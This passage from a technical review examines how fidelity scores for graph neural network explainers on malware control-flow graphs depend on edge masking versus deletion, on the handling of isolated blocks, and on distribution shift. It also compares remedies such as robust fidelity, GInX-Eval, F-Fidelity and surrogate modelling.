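Like the two fidelity studies by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, the studies by Herath and colleagues and by Higgins and colleagues don't include a random ranking for comparison. This matters most for the weak results. Given only the top 10% of blocks from GNNExplainer, the GNN in the 2022 study was 10.5% accurate, barely above the 8.3% it would get by always predicting the same family. If a random tenth of the blocks gave the same accuracy, GNNExplainer's ranking would be useless at that size. If random blocks gave 30%, the ranking would be worse than random, and CFGExplainer's 52.4% would be less impressive.

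The block-level results of Higgins and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Without coarsening, removing the explanation changed 62% of the labels, while removing everything else changed 11%. The explanation covers a tenth of the blocks and, since each edge touches two blocks, could include as little as 3% of the edges in an average PMML graph. With a random ranking, the larger deletion should normally change more labels, so integrated gradients almost certainly found something that this classifier depends on. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that an edge ranking on malware carries information about the model. Higgins and colleagues obtained it with TES, so it doesn't depend on a rule that keeps the subgraph connected.

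It is less certain what integrated gradients found. Its top edges may carry the code evidence behind the classification, or they may just join blocks with many connections, where deleting a few edges breaks up the graph and changes many node degrees. It would help to repeat the deletions with edges ranked by how many connections their blocks have, without using the classifier. If those deletions also changed about 60% of the labels, the high Fidelity+ would be little evidence that the code the edges connect matters to the classification.

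## What changes in the model when an edge is removed?

Fidelity scores depend on removing edges, which software can do in more than one way. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two operations that evaluations often treat as one. Message suppression, or masking, sets the message along an edge to zero but leaves the edge in the graph. Structural deletion removes the edge before the network runs, so the network recomputes everything that depends on the edges, including node degrees. A tester can also alter nodes, either by deleting those that have lost all their edges or by setting some nodes' features to zero while their edges still carry messages.

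### One edge in a three-node graph

In an example undirected graph with three nodes, v is linked to a and b, which are not linked to each other. Every node also has a self-loop, so v has degree 3 and a and b each have degree 2. In the GCN update for v, its own vector therefore has a weight of 1/3 (0.333), and the vectors of a and b each have a weight of 1/√6 (0.408).

Masking the message from a leaves the weight of b's message at 0.408 and the weight of v's own vector at 0.333. Deleting the edge also removes a's message, but it lowers v's degree to 2, which raises both weights to 0.5.

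Suppose each node has a single feature, 4 for a and 1 for v and b, and ignore the weight matrix and the nonlinearity. The new value of v is 2.37 in the intact graph, 0.74 after masking the edge from a, and 1.00 after deleting it. If a's feature were 0 instead, masking its message would change nothing at v, but deletion would still raise v from 0.74 to 1.00. Deleting an edge can therefore change the output even when the edge's message is zero.

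The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric uses masking, even when the mask contains only zeros and ones. It passes the full list of edges to the model along with the mask, and in the library's tutorial (Debian's *File: create_gnn.rst*), the GCN weights are calculated before message passing. The library can also extract the explanation as a smaller graph (Debian's *File: explanation.py*), and running the GCN on that graph amounts to structural deletion. Two researchers could therefore use the same library, model and explanation and report different fidelities. The consistency study on malware rebuilds the graph from the kept edges, so its accuracies come from deletion.

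### When masking and deletion agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the readout depends only on the final node vectors.

The first condition is that adding a zero message never changes the result of the aggregation. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because the zero still counts as a message. If a node receives the messages 2 and 4, masking the 4 gives a mean of 1, while deleting it gives a mean of 2.

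The second condition is that the weight of a surviving message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. The GCN violates this condition because it normalizes messages by node degree. GATv2, which weights neighbours by learned attention, also violates it, because the attention weights at each node add up to 1, so removing one neighbour raises the weights of the others. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums its messages with a weight of 1 each and meets both conditions.

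For layers that sum their messages, the difference between deletion and masking at node $v$ in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u \in \text{surviving}} \big[c_{uv}^{\text{deleted}} - c_{uv}^{\text{intact}}\big]\,\psi(x_u, x_v),$$

where $\psi$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ is its weight. In the three-node graph, counting the self-loop, this is (0.5 − 0.408) + (0.5 − 0.333) = 0.26, which is the gap between 1.00 and 0.74. The message from a does not appear in the sum. The entire gap comes from messages that nobody removed.

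The team tested how large the gap can get by removing every possible set of edges from a small graph and running untrained networks on the results. The largest gap in a logit, the raw class score before the softmax, was 0 for GIN, 0.410 for a network that averages its messages, 0.605 for the GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

A larger change in the weights doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap. If the weights of two messages, 1 and −1, both rise by 2, the changes cancel and the gap is zero. If the weight of a single message of 1 rises by 1, the gap is 1. Finding out how much the choice of operation matters therefore requires running both operations, not just looking at the degrees in a malware graph.

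### Blocks that lose all their edges

After the deletion in the three-node graph, node a has only its self-loop. The self-loop's weight rises from 1/2 to 1, so the node's value is 4, compared with 2.41 in the intact graph. The effect of keeping or dropping this isolated node differs with each kind of pooling. The table gives the pooled values after one GCN layer, with the same features as before. Masking here blocks messages in both directions.

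| Operation | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact graph) | 5.69 | 1.90 | 2.41 |
| Mask the messages between a and v | 3.65 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Delete the edge, keep a | 6.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Delete the edge, drop a | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Set a's feature to zero, keep the edge | 2.06 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Deleting the edge raises the pooled sum, mean and maximum if node a is kept, and lowers all three if node a is dropped. Under sum pooling, dropping a node removes its contribution. Under mean pooling, it also changes the number of nodes in the average. Under maximum pooling, a single isolated node can determine the result, as node a does here, while dropping a node whose values are all below the maximum has no effect.

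Whether the tester keeps or drops isolated blocks can make a very large difference in a test of Fidelity− on malware. The top 5% of edges in an average BODMAS graph can touch at most 6,604 of its 63,226 blocks. If the tester keeps every block, at least about 90% of them are isolated, and they make up the same share of the average under mean pooling. The explanation's edges can then have little effect on the result, however well the explainer chose them. If the tester drops the isolated blocks, mean pooling averages only the blocks in the explanation, but under sum pooling the total shrinks to perhaps a tenth of its usual size, which could change the prediction by itself.

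The same choice affects the rest graph. *EiG-Search* (2024), which searches for explanations made of edges, computes Fidelity+ on the subgraph formed by the remaining edges and contrasts this with removing the explanation's nodes as well. In the four-block decoding program, let the explanation consist of the two loop edges between B and C. There are then three possible rest graphs:

- Keeping every block leaves A, B, C and D with two edges, and C is isolated.
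- Keeping only blocks that still have an edge leaves A, B and D with the same two edges. The `xor` in C is gone.
- Removing the explanation's blocks leaves A and D with no edges, since both remaining edges touched B.

If the classifier relies on the instructions in C and would recognise them without the loop, the first rest graph preserves the evidence it uses and the second does not. The same ranking would therefore have a low Fidelity+ in the first test and a high Fidelity+ in the second.

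*On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of isolated nodes in a test that retrains the network on the selected edges. On two datasets without node features, dropping these nodes made no significant difference. But on the MUTAG molecules, a network retrained on very few edges was 65% accurate with the isolated nodes and 17% accurate without them. On the enzyme dataset ENZYME, the figures were 85% and 65%.

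These accuracies don't directly measure how much information the nodes hold, because the team tested the retrained networks on intact graphs. MUTAG has two classes, so an accuracy of 17% is worse than random guessing and suggests that the network had learned a pattern that led it to the wrong class on full molecules. But the results show that node features can support a prediction with hardly any edges.

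Rezaei and colleagues recommend dropping isolated nodes, since a lone atom is not a meaningful part of a molecule and the aim is to measure the importance of edges. The first reason is weaker for malware, where a block without edges still contains code that an analyst can read. The second is debatable for any graph, because dropping a node also removes its features, so the test measures both features and edges. Keeping the nodes gives a cleaner test of the edges, although it may show that they matter very little. Reporting results with and without the isolated nodes would separate the effect of the edges from the effect of the code.

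### Zeroed features in SubgraphX's evaluation

SubgraphX's original evaluation zeroed the features of the explanation's nodes, which is the operation in the last row of the table. In the three-node graph, zeroing a's features has the same effect on v in the first layer as masking the message from a. But a still receives a message from v and can send it on in the next layer, so a node with zeroed features in the middle of a graph can relay information between its neighbours.

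Zero is also an arbitrary baseline. *GInX-Eval* supports the observation that tests using a baseline favour parts of the graph far from it. A block whose features are already close to zero appears unimportant because zeroing them hardly changes the input.

Bajaj and colleagues object that SubgraphX's reported fidelity came from a test in which the explanation's nodes could still pass messages. In their own experiments, they blocked messages on the explanation's edges, which they say completely prevents the explanation's nodes from taking part in message passing. SubgraphX's fidelity dropped significantly in these experiments.

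That last claim goes too far. To compare SubgraphX with edge explainers, they converted the nodes it selected into the edges between those nodes. The test blocked only these edges, so the selected nodes could still send messages to the rest of the graph. If SubgraphX selected B and C in the decoding program, the test would block the two loop edges, but B could still send its features to D. The original test would instead have removed the features of B and C and kept all their connections. Because the two tests measure different things, a lower score on the edge test doesn't prove that SubgraphX's original score was inflated.

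Di Mauro and colleagues also compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer, removing the same number of edges for each by structural deletion. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted label more often in seven of the nine dataset and network combinations they completed. This fits the drop Bajaj and colleagues observed, but the same caveat applies, and Di Mauro and colleagues decline to rank the two explainers on this basis.

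### Code left behind in CFGExplainer's graphs

CFGExplainer's pruning algorithm deletes a block's edges but keeps its features, which is nearly the reverse of SubgraphX's test. Herath and colleagues describe the pruned matrix as having the node removed, but the block is still an input to the network.

Because the classifier feeds all the block vectors to a dense layer instead of pooling them, a block whose edges have been removed can still influence the prediction through its own position in that layer's input. The block's features include its degree, which stays in the feature matrix after the edges are removed, so the network can still receive some information about the deleted connections.

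The published description of the evaluation doesn't specify whether the removed blocks kept their features when the classifier received the subgraphs, so finding out would require checking the evaluation code.

A cleaner way to remove a block would have been to set its features to zero along with its edges. The block would then have been identical to the empty nodes that pad small graphs, which were present throughout the classifier's training.

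### How much the choice changes fidelity

An explainer also perturbs the model when it computes its scores. Integrated gradients, for instance, gradually raises a mask value on each edge. If the explainer applies the mask before the GCN computes its degrees, weakening an edge lowers the degrees and changes the weights of other edges. If it applies the mask to the finished message, the degrees stay fixed. The first method resembles structural deletion and the second resembles masking, and they can rank the same edges differently.

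Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking does better when the tester removes edges in the way the explainer assumed. For each graph they built one ranking with each construction, then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges from each ranking, once by deletion and once by masking. They measured the area under the curve of output changes:

$$F = \int_0^{0.5} \big[z_c(G) - z_c(G \text{ without the top } q)\big]\,dq.$$

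Here $z_c$ is the logit of the class that the model predicted on the intact graph, and $q$ is the fraction of edges removed. This gives four areas. In their notation, the first letter says how the explainer built the ranking and the second how the tester removed the edges, with S for structural deletion and M for message suppression. Two contrasts compare the rankings under the same test:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}.$$

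If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking has the larger area under its own operation. Their sum, $D = C_S + C_M$, measures how much the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. $D$ can be positive even if the same ranking has the larger area under both tests. For example, if $C_S = 2$ and $C_M = -1$, the structural ranking has the larger area both times, and $D$ is 1.

The experiments covered nine datasets of synthetic graphs, molecules and online discussions. For each combination of dataset and network, the team trained 40 models, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. In all nine GIN combinations, the logits after deletion and masking differed by less than 0.00001, as the proof predicts. After the team excluded classifiers that had barely learned their task, eleven GCN and GATv2 combinations remained.

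$D$ was clearly positive in ten of the eleven cases, and in each of those it had the same sign for all ten seeds. In nine of those ten, each ranking had the larger area under its own operation. Some of the differences were large. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, $C_S$ was 0.892 over a range of width 0.5, so the structural ranking had an average advantage of about 1.8 logits when the tester deleted edges.

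One exception was a synthetic task about the distance between two motifs, where the message-based ranking had the larger area under both tests. Another was BA-2Motifs, where the GCN has to tell a house-shaped motif from a ring. There, $D$ averaged −0.263, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was +0.43 for two-layer networks and −0.92 for four-layer ones, so the sign of $D$ can depend on depth even for one dataset and one type of network.

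The result also depends on which output the tester records. When the team used the probability instead of the logit, $D$ on BA-2Motifs became clearly positive, at 0.043. A logit can fall without changing the probability if the other class's logit falls by the same amount.

The unit of removal also matters. The software represents an undirected edge as two directed edges, and the main experiments ranked and removed each direction separately. When the team treated the two directions as one unit, each ranking had the larger area under its own operation in all eleven combinations. The unit matters for control flow graphs because the loop between B and C consists of two edges in opposite directions. If a classifier ignores direction and merges them into one connection, deleting only the edge from C to B doesn't change the merged graph. That edge would then have a Fidelity+ of zero, even though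 it has the highest score in the program.

GNNExplainer gave less regular results. With its ranking held fixed, the area on the logit was clearly larger under masking in five of eleven combinations and clearly larger under deletion in two, so neither operation is always the stricter test. When the team built both versions of GNNExplainer's mask, each version had the larger area under its own operation in only four combinations. Runs on the same graph from different starting values often produced weakly correlated rankings, and the rankings did not reliably settle in a pilot with up to 1,600 optimization steps. This instability could also account for some of GNNExplainer's poor results on malware.

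None of these experiments used malware, and they left out graphs with more than 4,000 directed edges, while BODMAS graphs average about 66,000. All the networks used sum pooling and kept their isolated nodes. The size of the effect on malware graphs is therefore unknown, but the GCNs in the malware studies use the same degree normalization that produces it. If the integrated gradients scores in the consistency study came from masks on finished messages, as in PyTorch Geometric, then the study's deletion tests used the $F_{MS}$ pairing. In nine of the eleven combinations, a structural version of integrated gradients had a larger area on that kind of test, so the malware results may understate how well integrated gradients can perform.

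Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither masking nor deletion correct in general. Masking suits questions about the message itself, such as whether the classifier uses what block C sends to block B, while deletion suits questions about the program's structure, such as whether the classifier would classify the program the same way if the jump did not exist. Both can produce inputs or internal values that did not occur in training.

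### What a study has to report

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that every fidelity score come with the operation, the recorded output, the target class and the unit of removal. For malware graphs, where blocks have features and many of them can become isolated, another researcher would need more than that to reproduce a score:

- whether the test masks messages or deletes edges, and whether the network recomputes its degrees or attention weights;
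- where the explainer applied its own mask, before or after normalization;
- whether one unit is a directed edge, a pair of opposite edges or a block;
- which blocks remain in each of the two test graphs, and whether removed blocks keep their features;
- whether features computed from the graph, such as a block's degree, change after the deletion;
- how the readout combines the blocks, including any padding;
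- whether the score uses a logit, a probability or a label, and for which class.

When the research question doesn't favour one operation, a study can report both. In the protocol with 19 budgets, reporting both raises the number of classifier runs per program from 39 to 77 rather than 78, because both tests share the run on the whole graph. The explainer has to run again only if the study also compares two ways of building the ranking.

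Comparing edge masking with edge deletion on a GIN with sum aggregation tests the code. The two must give the same result if both keep all the nodes and their features, so any difference larger than rounding error indicates a bug.

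## Does a changed prediction show importance, or only an unfamiliar graph?

Fidelity tests run malware classifiers on fragments of programs, although the classifiers were trained on whole ones. If deleting some edges changes the prediction, those edges may have carried the evidence, or the graph may have become so unlike a program that the classifier's output means little. This difference between the test graphs and the training graphs is called distribution shift. Degree normalization makes a deletion more disruptive, but distribution shift would occur even without it.

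Deleting even one edge can produce an unusual graph. In the decoding program, block C ends with a jump to B. If the tester deletes that edge and keeps C, the block's features still record a jump, but the graph has no edge for it. Disassemblers sometimes miss a jump target, so the training data may contain a few such blocks, but a test that deletes thousands of edges creates far more of them.

An analyst wants to know what the classifier relied on in the original program, although faithfulness concerns whatever the model computes, including its output on an unfamiliar graph. If deleting almost any 3,000 edges would have changed the prediction, the change is very weak evidence that the classifier relied on the 3,000 that the explainer chose.

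### A benign program with the edge density of malware

The average graph sizes that Shokouhinejad and colleagues give in the mixture-of-experts paper show how this could happen:

| Graph | Blocks | Edges | Edges per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benign program | 9,059 | 15,171 | 1.67 |
| The same program without 5,710 of its edges | 9,059 | 9,461 | 1.04 |
| Average BODMAS malware | 63,226 | 66,034 | 1.04 |
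| Average PMML malware | 14,247 | 23,978 | 1.68 |

Deleting any set of about 38% of the benign program's edges while keeping its blocks gives it the edge density of BODMAS malware. A classifier that had learned to treat a density close to 1 as a sign of malware might then switch from "benign" to "malicious", in which case even a random ranking of edges would get a high Fidelity+.

This is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that the classifier uses edge density, and density alone would predict the label poorly, because PMML programs make up three-quarters of the malware and are as dense as benign ones. The thinned program is also much smaller than typical BODMAS malware, so the classifier may have seen nothing like it in either class.

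The usual protocol already contains a partial check. Fidelity+ at a budget $b$ removes the top-ranked share $b$ of the edges, and Fidelity− at a budget of $1-b$ removes the bottom-ranked share $b$. Both deletions are the same size, so they have the same effect on density if the tester keeps all the blocks. The useful quantity is the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(b) = \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}(b) - \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}(1-b).$$

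If edges are ranked at random, the expected gap between the effects of removing the top and bottom edges is zero. If removing the top 40% changes 50% of the labels and removing the bottom 40% changes 45%, the ranking accounts for only five percentage points. Shokouhinejad and colleagues measured both fidelities at budgets from 5% to 95%, so they could compute this gap without running the classifier again.

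The gap can still partly reflect distribution shift. High-scoring edges may cluster around blocks with many connections, and deleting them could damage the graph more than deleting the same number of edges elsewhere. Several groups have therefore tried to change the test.

### Robust fidelity removes a little at a time

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* begins with a definition of what an explanation should achieve. An explanation subgraph $S$ is good if, once we know that a graph contains $S$, the rest of the graph provides almost no further information about the prediction $\hat{Y}$. With the mutual information averaged over the explanations, the two conditions are

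$$I(\hat{Y}; G \mid S \subseteq G) \le \zeta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|S| \le s,$$

where $\zeta$ is a small number and $s$ is a limit on the average number of edges. If a classifier calls every program with the decoding loop malicious, the loop meets the first condition with $\zeta = 0$.

The definition concerns predictions for graphs that *contain* the loop. Ordinary Fidelity− uses the classifier's prediction for the loop alone, and the data may contain no such program. A classifier can be accurate on every realistic program with the loop and still make an arbitrary prediction when given only the loop.

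The paper also defines an explanation of the task, which uses the true label instead of the prediction. The two explanations can differ. For example, explaining a classifier that always answers "malicious" requires no evidence, however complicated real malware is. If there are two classes and the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, an explanation that leaves $\zeta$ bits of information about the prediction unexplained leaves at most $\zeta + h(\epsilon)$ bits about the true label unexplained, where $h$ is the binary entropy. For the consistency study's error rate of 5.26%, $h(\epsilon)$ is about 0.30 bits. The labels in that study carry only about 0.71 bits in total, so even a perfect explanation of the classifier could leave much of the task unexplained.

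That result depends on the stability condition that any graph containing another graph's explanation must have that same explanation. This condition may hold in datasets where each graph contains one decisive motif, but it is unlikely to hold for malware. If the decoding loop is the explanation for one program and a file-encryption routine is the explanation for another, a third program containing both would need two different explanations.

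To show how ordinary fidelity can fail, the paper constructs a task with random graphs. With probability $q$, a graph also contains a cycle through all its nodes. The label is 1 if the cycle is present and the graph has at least about half the usual number of edges. The classifier follows this rule exactly, so an explainer that returns the cycle is ideal. But the cycle alone has too few edges, so the classifier outputs 0 for it. Both fidelities then equal $q$, and their difference, which should be large, is zero.

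The paper gives a difference of $2q - 1$ for an explainer that returns a large random set of edges, which would score higher than the ideal explainer whenever $q$ exceeds one half. That figure looks wrong, because neither the random set nor its complement is likely to contain the whole cycle, so both fidelities should again be $q$. The random explainer would then tie with the ideal one, which is still a problem for the measure.

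Robust fidelity keeps the test graphs closer to the originals. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that selects each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. With $p_i$ as the probability of the true class, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(G_i) - p_i(G_i \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S_i))\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(G_i) - p_i(S_i \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G_i \setminus S_i))\big].$$

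The first measure removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of everything else. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary measures. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ measures nothing, because the graph doesn't change. The experiments use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and average over 50 random samples per graph.

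The team tested the measures on four datasets with known motifs. They gradually degraded the true explanation by removing motif edges and adding irrelevant ones, then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edits. A correct version of Fidelity+ should fall as the edits accumulate, so its ideal correlation is −1.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
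|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

One MUTAG molecule shows where this large improvement comes from. Lower Fidelity− scores are better, but ordinary Fidelity− was 0.627 when the classifier received only the true motif and −0.030 for a deliberately wrong explanation. Robust Fidelity− put them in the right order, at 0.303 for the true motif and 0.352 for the wrong explanation.

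The robust measure also failed on Tree-Grid with a GIN, where it ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. The paper suggests that GIN generalizes poorly on that dataset, but its accuracy table gives GIN 97% on the test set and GCN 94%. Another possibility is that this GIN doesn't rely on the motif. The experiment assumes that an accurate classifier uses the motif, so it can't show whether the measure is bad or the model uses something else.

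### What partial removal measures

Partial removal also asks a different question. Take the three two-edge networks from the discussion of joint effects, and let the explanation contain both edges. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0 in every network. Removing each with a probability of 0.1 gives very different average drops:

| Network | Remove both edges | Remove each with probability 0.1 |
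|---|---|---|
| Either edge is enough | 1 | 0.01 |
| Each contributes half | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0.19 |

Redundant evidence adds almost nothing to Robust Fidelity+, because deleting a random tenth of the explanation's edges rarely removes every copy. For malware with ten copies of the same routine, a complete explanation could score close to zero. At small $\alpha_1$, the measure mostly adds up the effects of deleting single edges, which is useful to know but is not the effect of deleting the whole explanation.

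The paper recommends setting the two new parameters close to full removal if the correct label changes smoothly as edges are removed, and removing less if it does not. Its experiments support small removals, but the range that works can be narrow. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Fidelity+ took the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. The researchers could see this because they knew the true motifs, but someone testing a malware classifier has no known motifs to check against.

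The default values may also be too harsh for some malware. With an explanation of 5% of the edges, $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ removes about 6,270 edges from an average BODMAS graph. If the graph was connected, it could lose at most about 2,800 edges without splitting, so this removal breaks it into nearly 3,500 pieces or more. The same setting disturbs an average benign graph only mildly, removing about 1,440 edges and lowering its density from 1.67 to 1.52.

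Running time is a smaller problem. On MUTAG with a GCN, the evaluation took 302 seconds instead of 57, and the paper reports that average scores were stable with as few as ten samples. But with 50 samples at each of 19 budgets, the usual protocol grows from 39 classifier runs per program to 1,901.

### GInX-Eval retrains the classifier on damaged graphs

If the classifier has never seen damaged graphs, one can train it on some. *GInX-Eval* removes the top-ranked 10% of edges from every graph in both the training set and the test set, fine-tunes the classifier on the altered training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the altered test graphs. It repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on. The GInX score after removing a share $t$ is

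$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{Accuracy}(t).$$

A high score means that the classifier couldn't recover even after it had adapted to the missing edges. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards a ranking that puts the damaging deletions first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big].$$

EdgeRank is 0.40 if accuracy falls by 0.4 in the first step and then stays level, but only 0.08 if the same fall comes in the last step.

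Probably the clearest evidence of distribution shift in these papers comes from experiments on the synthetic BA-HouseGrid dataset, where the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a grid. The team built an "Inverse" ranking that removes the irrelevant edges first. The classifier's accuracy fell without fine-tuning, but not with it. Since the removed edges contained nothing the classifier needed, the fall must have come from the unfamiliar graphs. The same thing happened on MUTAG.

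The comparison of explainers raises some doubt about the malware ranking, in which gradient methods came first and GNNExplainer near the bottom. At the thresholds the team chose for comparison, gradient methods and Occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time, had the lowest GInX scores on every dataset except Benzene; GNNExplainer did better. The team had found largely the opposite order on the same datasets with ordinary faithfulness scores. The comparison used small graphs with GIN and GAT classifiers, so it doesn't overturn the malware ranking, but it shows that the ranking can depend on the test.

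The random baseline makes GNNExplainer's success less impressive. On every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges hurt the fine-tuned classifier's performance about as much as removing the true explanation. The team attributes this partly to correlations between edges, which mean that removing even a few random edges can hurt performance a lot. A test that often can't distinguish the true explanation from random edges isn't a strong basis for ranking explainers. The paper is also inconsistent about PGExplainer, which it describes in one place as no better than random and in another as doing well on the GInX score.

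A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the model being explained. Suppose nearly all the malware in a dataset contains both a decoding loop and an encryption routine, but the original classifier uses only the loop. A faithful explainer highlights the loop. When the tester removes the loop and fine-tunes the classifier, the classifier learns to use the encryption routine instead, and its accuracy hardly changes. The explanation then scores as uninformative on GInX, although it correctly identified what the original classifier used.

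The GInX score therefore measures how much information the removed edges held about the label that the classifier couldn't find elsewhere. The team partly accepts this point, noting that removing important edges may have no effect until all the edges correlated with them are gone. It replies that fine-tuning is necessary to separate lost information from distribution shift. It also describes the procedure as a validation tool that takes too much computation for routine use, which seems a fair role for it. A good GInX score would show that an edge ranking finds evidence specific to malware, but not that the deployed detector relies on that evidence.

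### F-Fidelity fine-tunes only once

Retraining separately for each explainer creates another problem, because the pattern of removed parts can reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), an earlier method for images. If an explainer always selected edges near the entry point in malware and near the exit in benign programs, a classifier trained on graphs without those edges could learn to predict the label from where edges are missing. Its accuracy would then stay high even if all the original evidence had been removed.

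F-Fidelity avoids this by fine-tuning a single copy of the classifier on inputs with randomly deleted parts, up to a share $\beta$ of each input. No explainer influences the deletions, and all explainers face the same fine-tuned copy. The evaluation then uses random partial removal, as in robust fidelity, but never removes more than the fine-tuning did. If a graph has $M$ edges and the explanation has $s$, the shares to remove from the explanation and from the rest are

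$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\left(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta M}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\!\left(\alpha^{-}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta M}{M-s}\right).$$

The values marked "orig" are the shares the tester wants to remove. Here $\alpha^{-}$ is a share removed, while $\alpha_2$ in robust fidelity is a share kept. For an average BODMAS graph with $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 6,600 edges. The tester could remove all of a 5% explanation, which has about 3,300 edges, but only about 10.5% of the remaining edges.

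Zheng and colleagues argue that F-Fidelity repairs two weaknesses of robust fidelity. A classifier may be unreliable even on slightly altered inputs, and fine-tuning should help with this. Removing a fixed share of a large explanation can also remove a large part of the graph, so F-Fidelity limits how much is removed. To test it, they added increasing amounts of random noise to a good explainer, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text.

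Those experiments did not include graphs, and graphs may be harder. Fine-tuning with random deletions removes edges throughout a program, whereas deleting a highly ranked routine removes many edges in one place. The fine-tuning therefore covers the number of missing edges but not their pattern. The fine-tuned copy is also still a different model from the original, even though it allows a fairer comparison between explainers than separate retraining does.

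### Explaining a surrogate

Distribution shift can affect the explanation as well as the test. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search for a mask by running the classifier on graphs with fractional edge weights, but the classifier was trained on edges with a weight of 1. Chen, Ni and colleagues show in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* that a GCN on BA-2motifs was accurate only when all the weights were close to 1. In one example, it predicted the wrong class when edges in the motif had weights of 0.9 and the others had weights of 0.3, even though the motif was almost intact. An explainer that uses gradients computed at such weights may therefore be following noise.

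Their method, STORE, trains a second classifier that can handle weighted graphs:

1. Train an explainer on the original classifier and select the top 90% of edges in each graph.
2. Give the selected edges random weights around a high mean, and the other edges random weights around a low one.
3. Train a surrogate classifier on the original graphs and the weighted ones.
4. Train the explainer again, this time on the surrogate.
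5. Repeat with the top 70% and then the top 50%.

The two weight distributions hardly overlap. If their means are 0.4 apart, the method sets the standard deviation to about 0.09, so that a weight from the lower distribution exceeds one from the upper about once in a thousand draws.

On datasets with known motifs, STORE improved most explainers' AUC-ROC, the probability that a random motif edge ranks above a random other edge. For PGExplainer on a GCN, AUC-ROC rose from 0.672 to 0.758 on BA-2motifs and from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG. GNNExplainer's score rose much less, and it fell slightly on Benzene. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.189 for the 0.774 on MUTAG.

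The surrogate may not classify graphs for the same reasons as the original model. Chen and colleagues address this concern with a proof and measurements. They prove that the two models share the same explanation if both are close to the best achievable accuracy and the task has a single, stable explanation. The assumption of a single explanation excludes the difficult cases. If a compiler's start-up code and the decoding loop each identify a malware family, the task has two explanations, and the models can use different ones with the same accuracy.

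The measurements are more informative:

| | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction from both models | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Agreement expected from accuracy alone | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Shared edges as a percentage of all edges selected for either model | 81.9% | 72.6% | 76.3% |

Chen and colleagues regard this agreement as high, but the two models disagreed on nearly one in five MUTAG molecules. In those cases, an explanation of the surrogate's answer is of little use for explaining the original model's answer. It would help to know how often two GCNs trained separately on the same data agree. If they also agree about 80% of the time, the surrogate is no closer to the original than any other model of the same kind.

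In the MUTAG experiments, the original GCN stayed accurate when the motif edges had low weights and the other edges high ones, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it may rely on spurious background structure. They count the surrogate's greater dependence on the motif as an improvement, and it may well be a better classifier. But if the original relied on the background, a faithful explanation of it should highlight the background. The higher AUC-ROC would then reflect a change in the model rather than a more faithful account of the original. For malware, explaining the surrogate instead could hide the kind of shortcut that an explanation ought to reveal.

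Other explainers leave the classifier unchanged and try to give it more natural inputs. As Chen and colleagues describe them, MixupExplainer places the explanation in a background taken from another graph, ProxyExplainer generates a realistic substitute graph, and D4Explainer uses a generative model, mainly to find changes that would alter the prediction. In their GCN experiments, MixupExplainer's more natural inputs did not always give a better ranking. It scored higher than PGExplainer on BA-2motifs (0.847 against 0.672) but lower on Alkane-Carbonyl (0.444 against 0.778).

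Such methods would be harder to use on control flow graphs. Transplanting a decoding loop into another program means choosing which blocks lead into it and where control goes next, and an arbitrary choice may produce the graph of a program that couldn't run. The rest of that program can also influence the prediction. Size is another obstacle, since a generator that considered every ordered pair of blocks in an average BODMAS program would have to process about four billion.

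### Applying the remedies to malware

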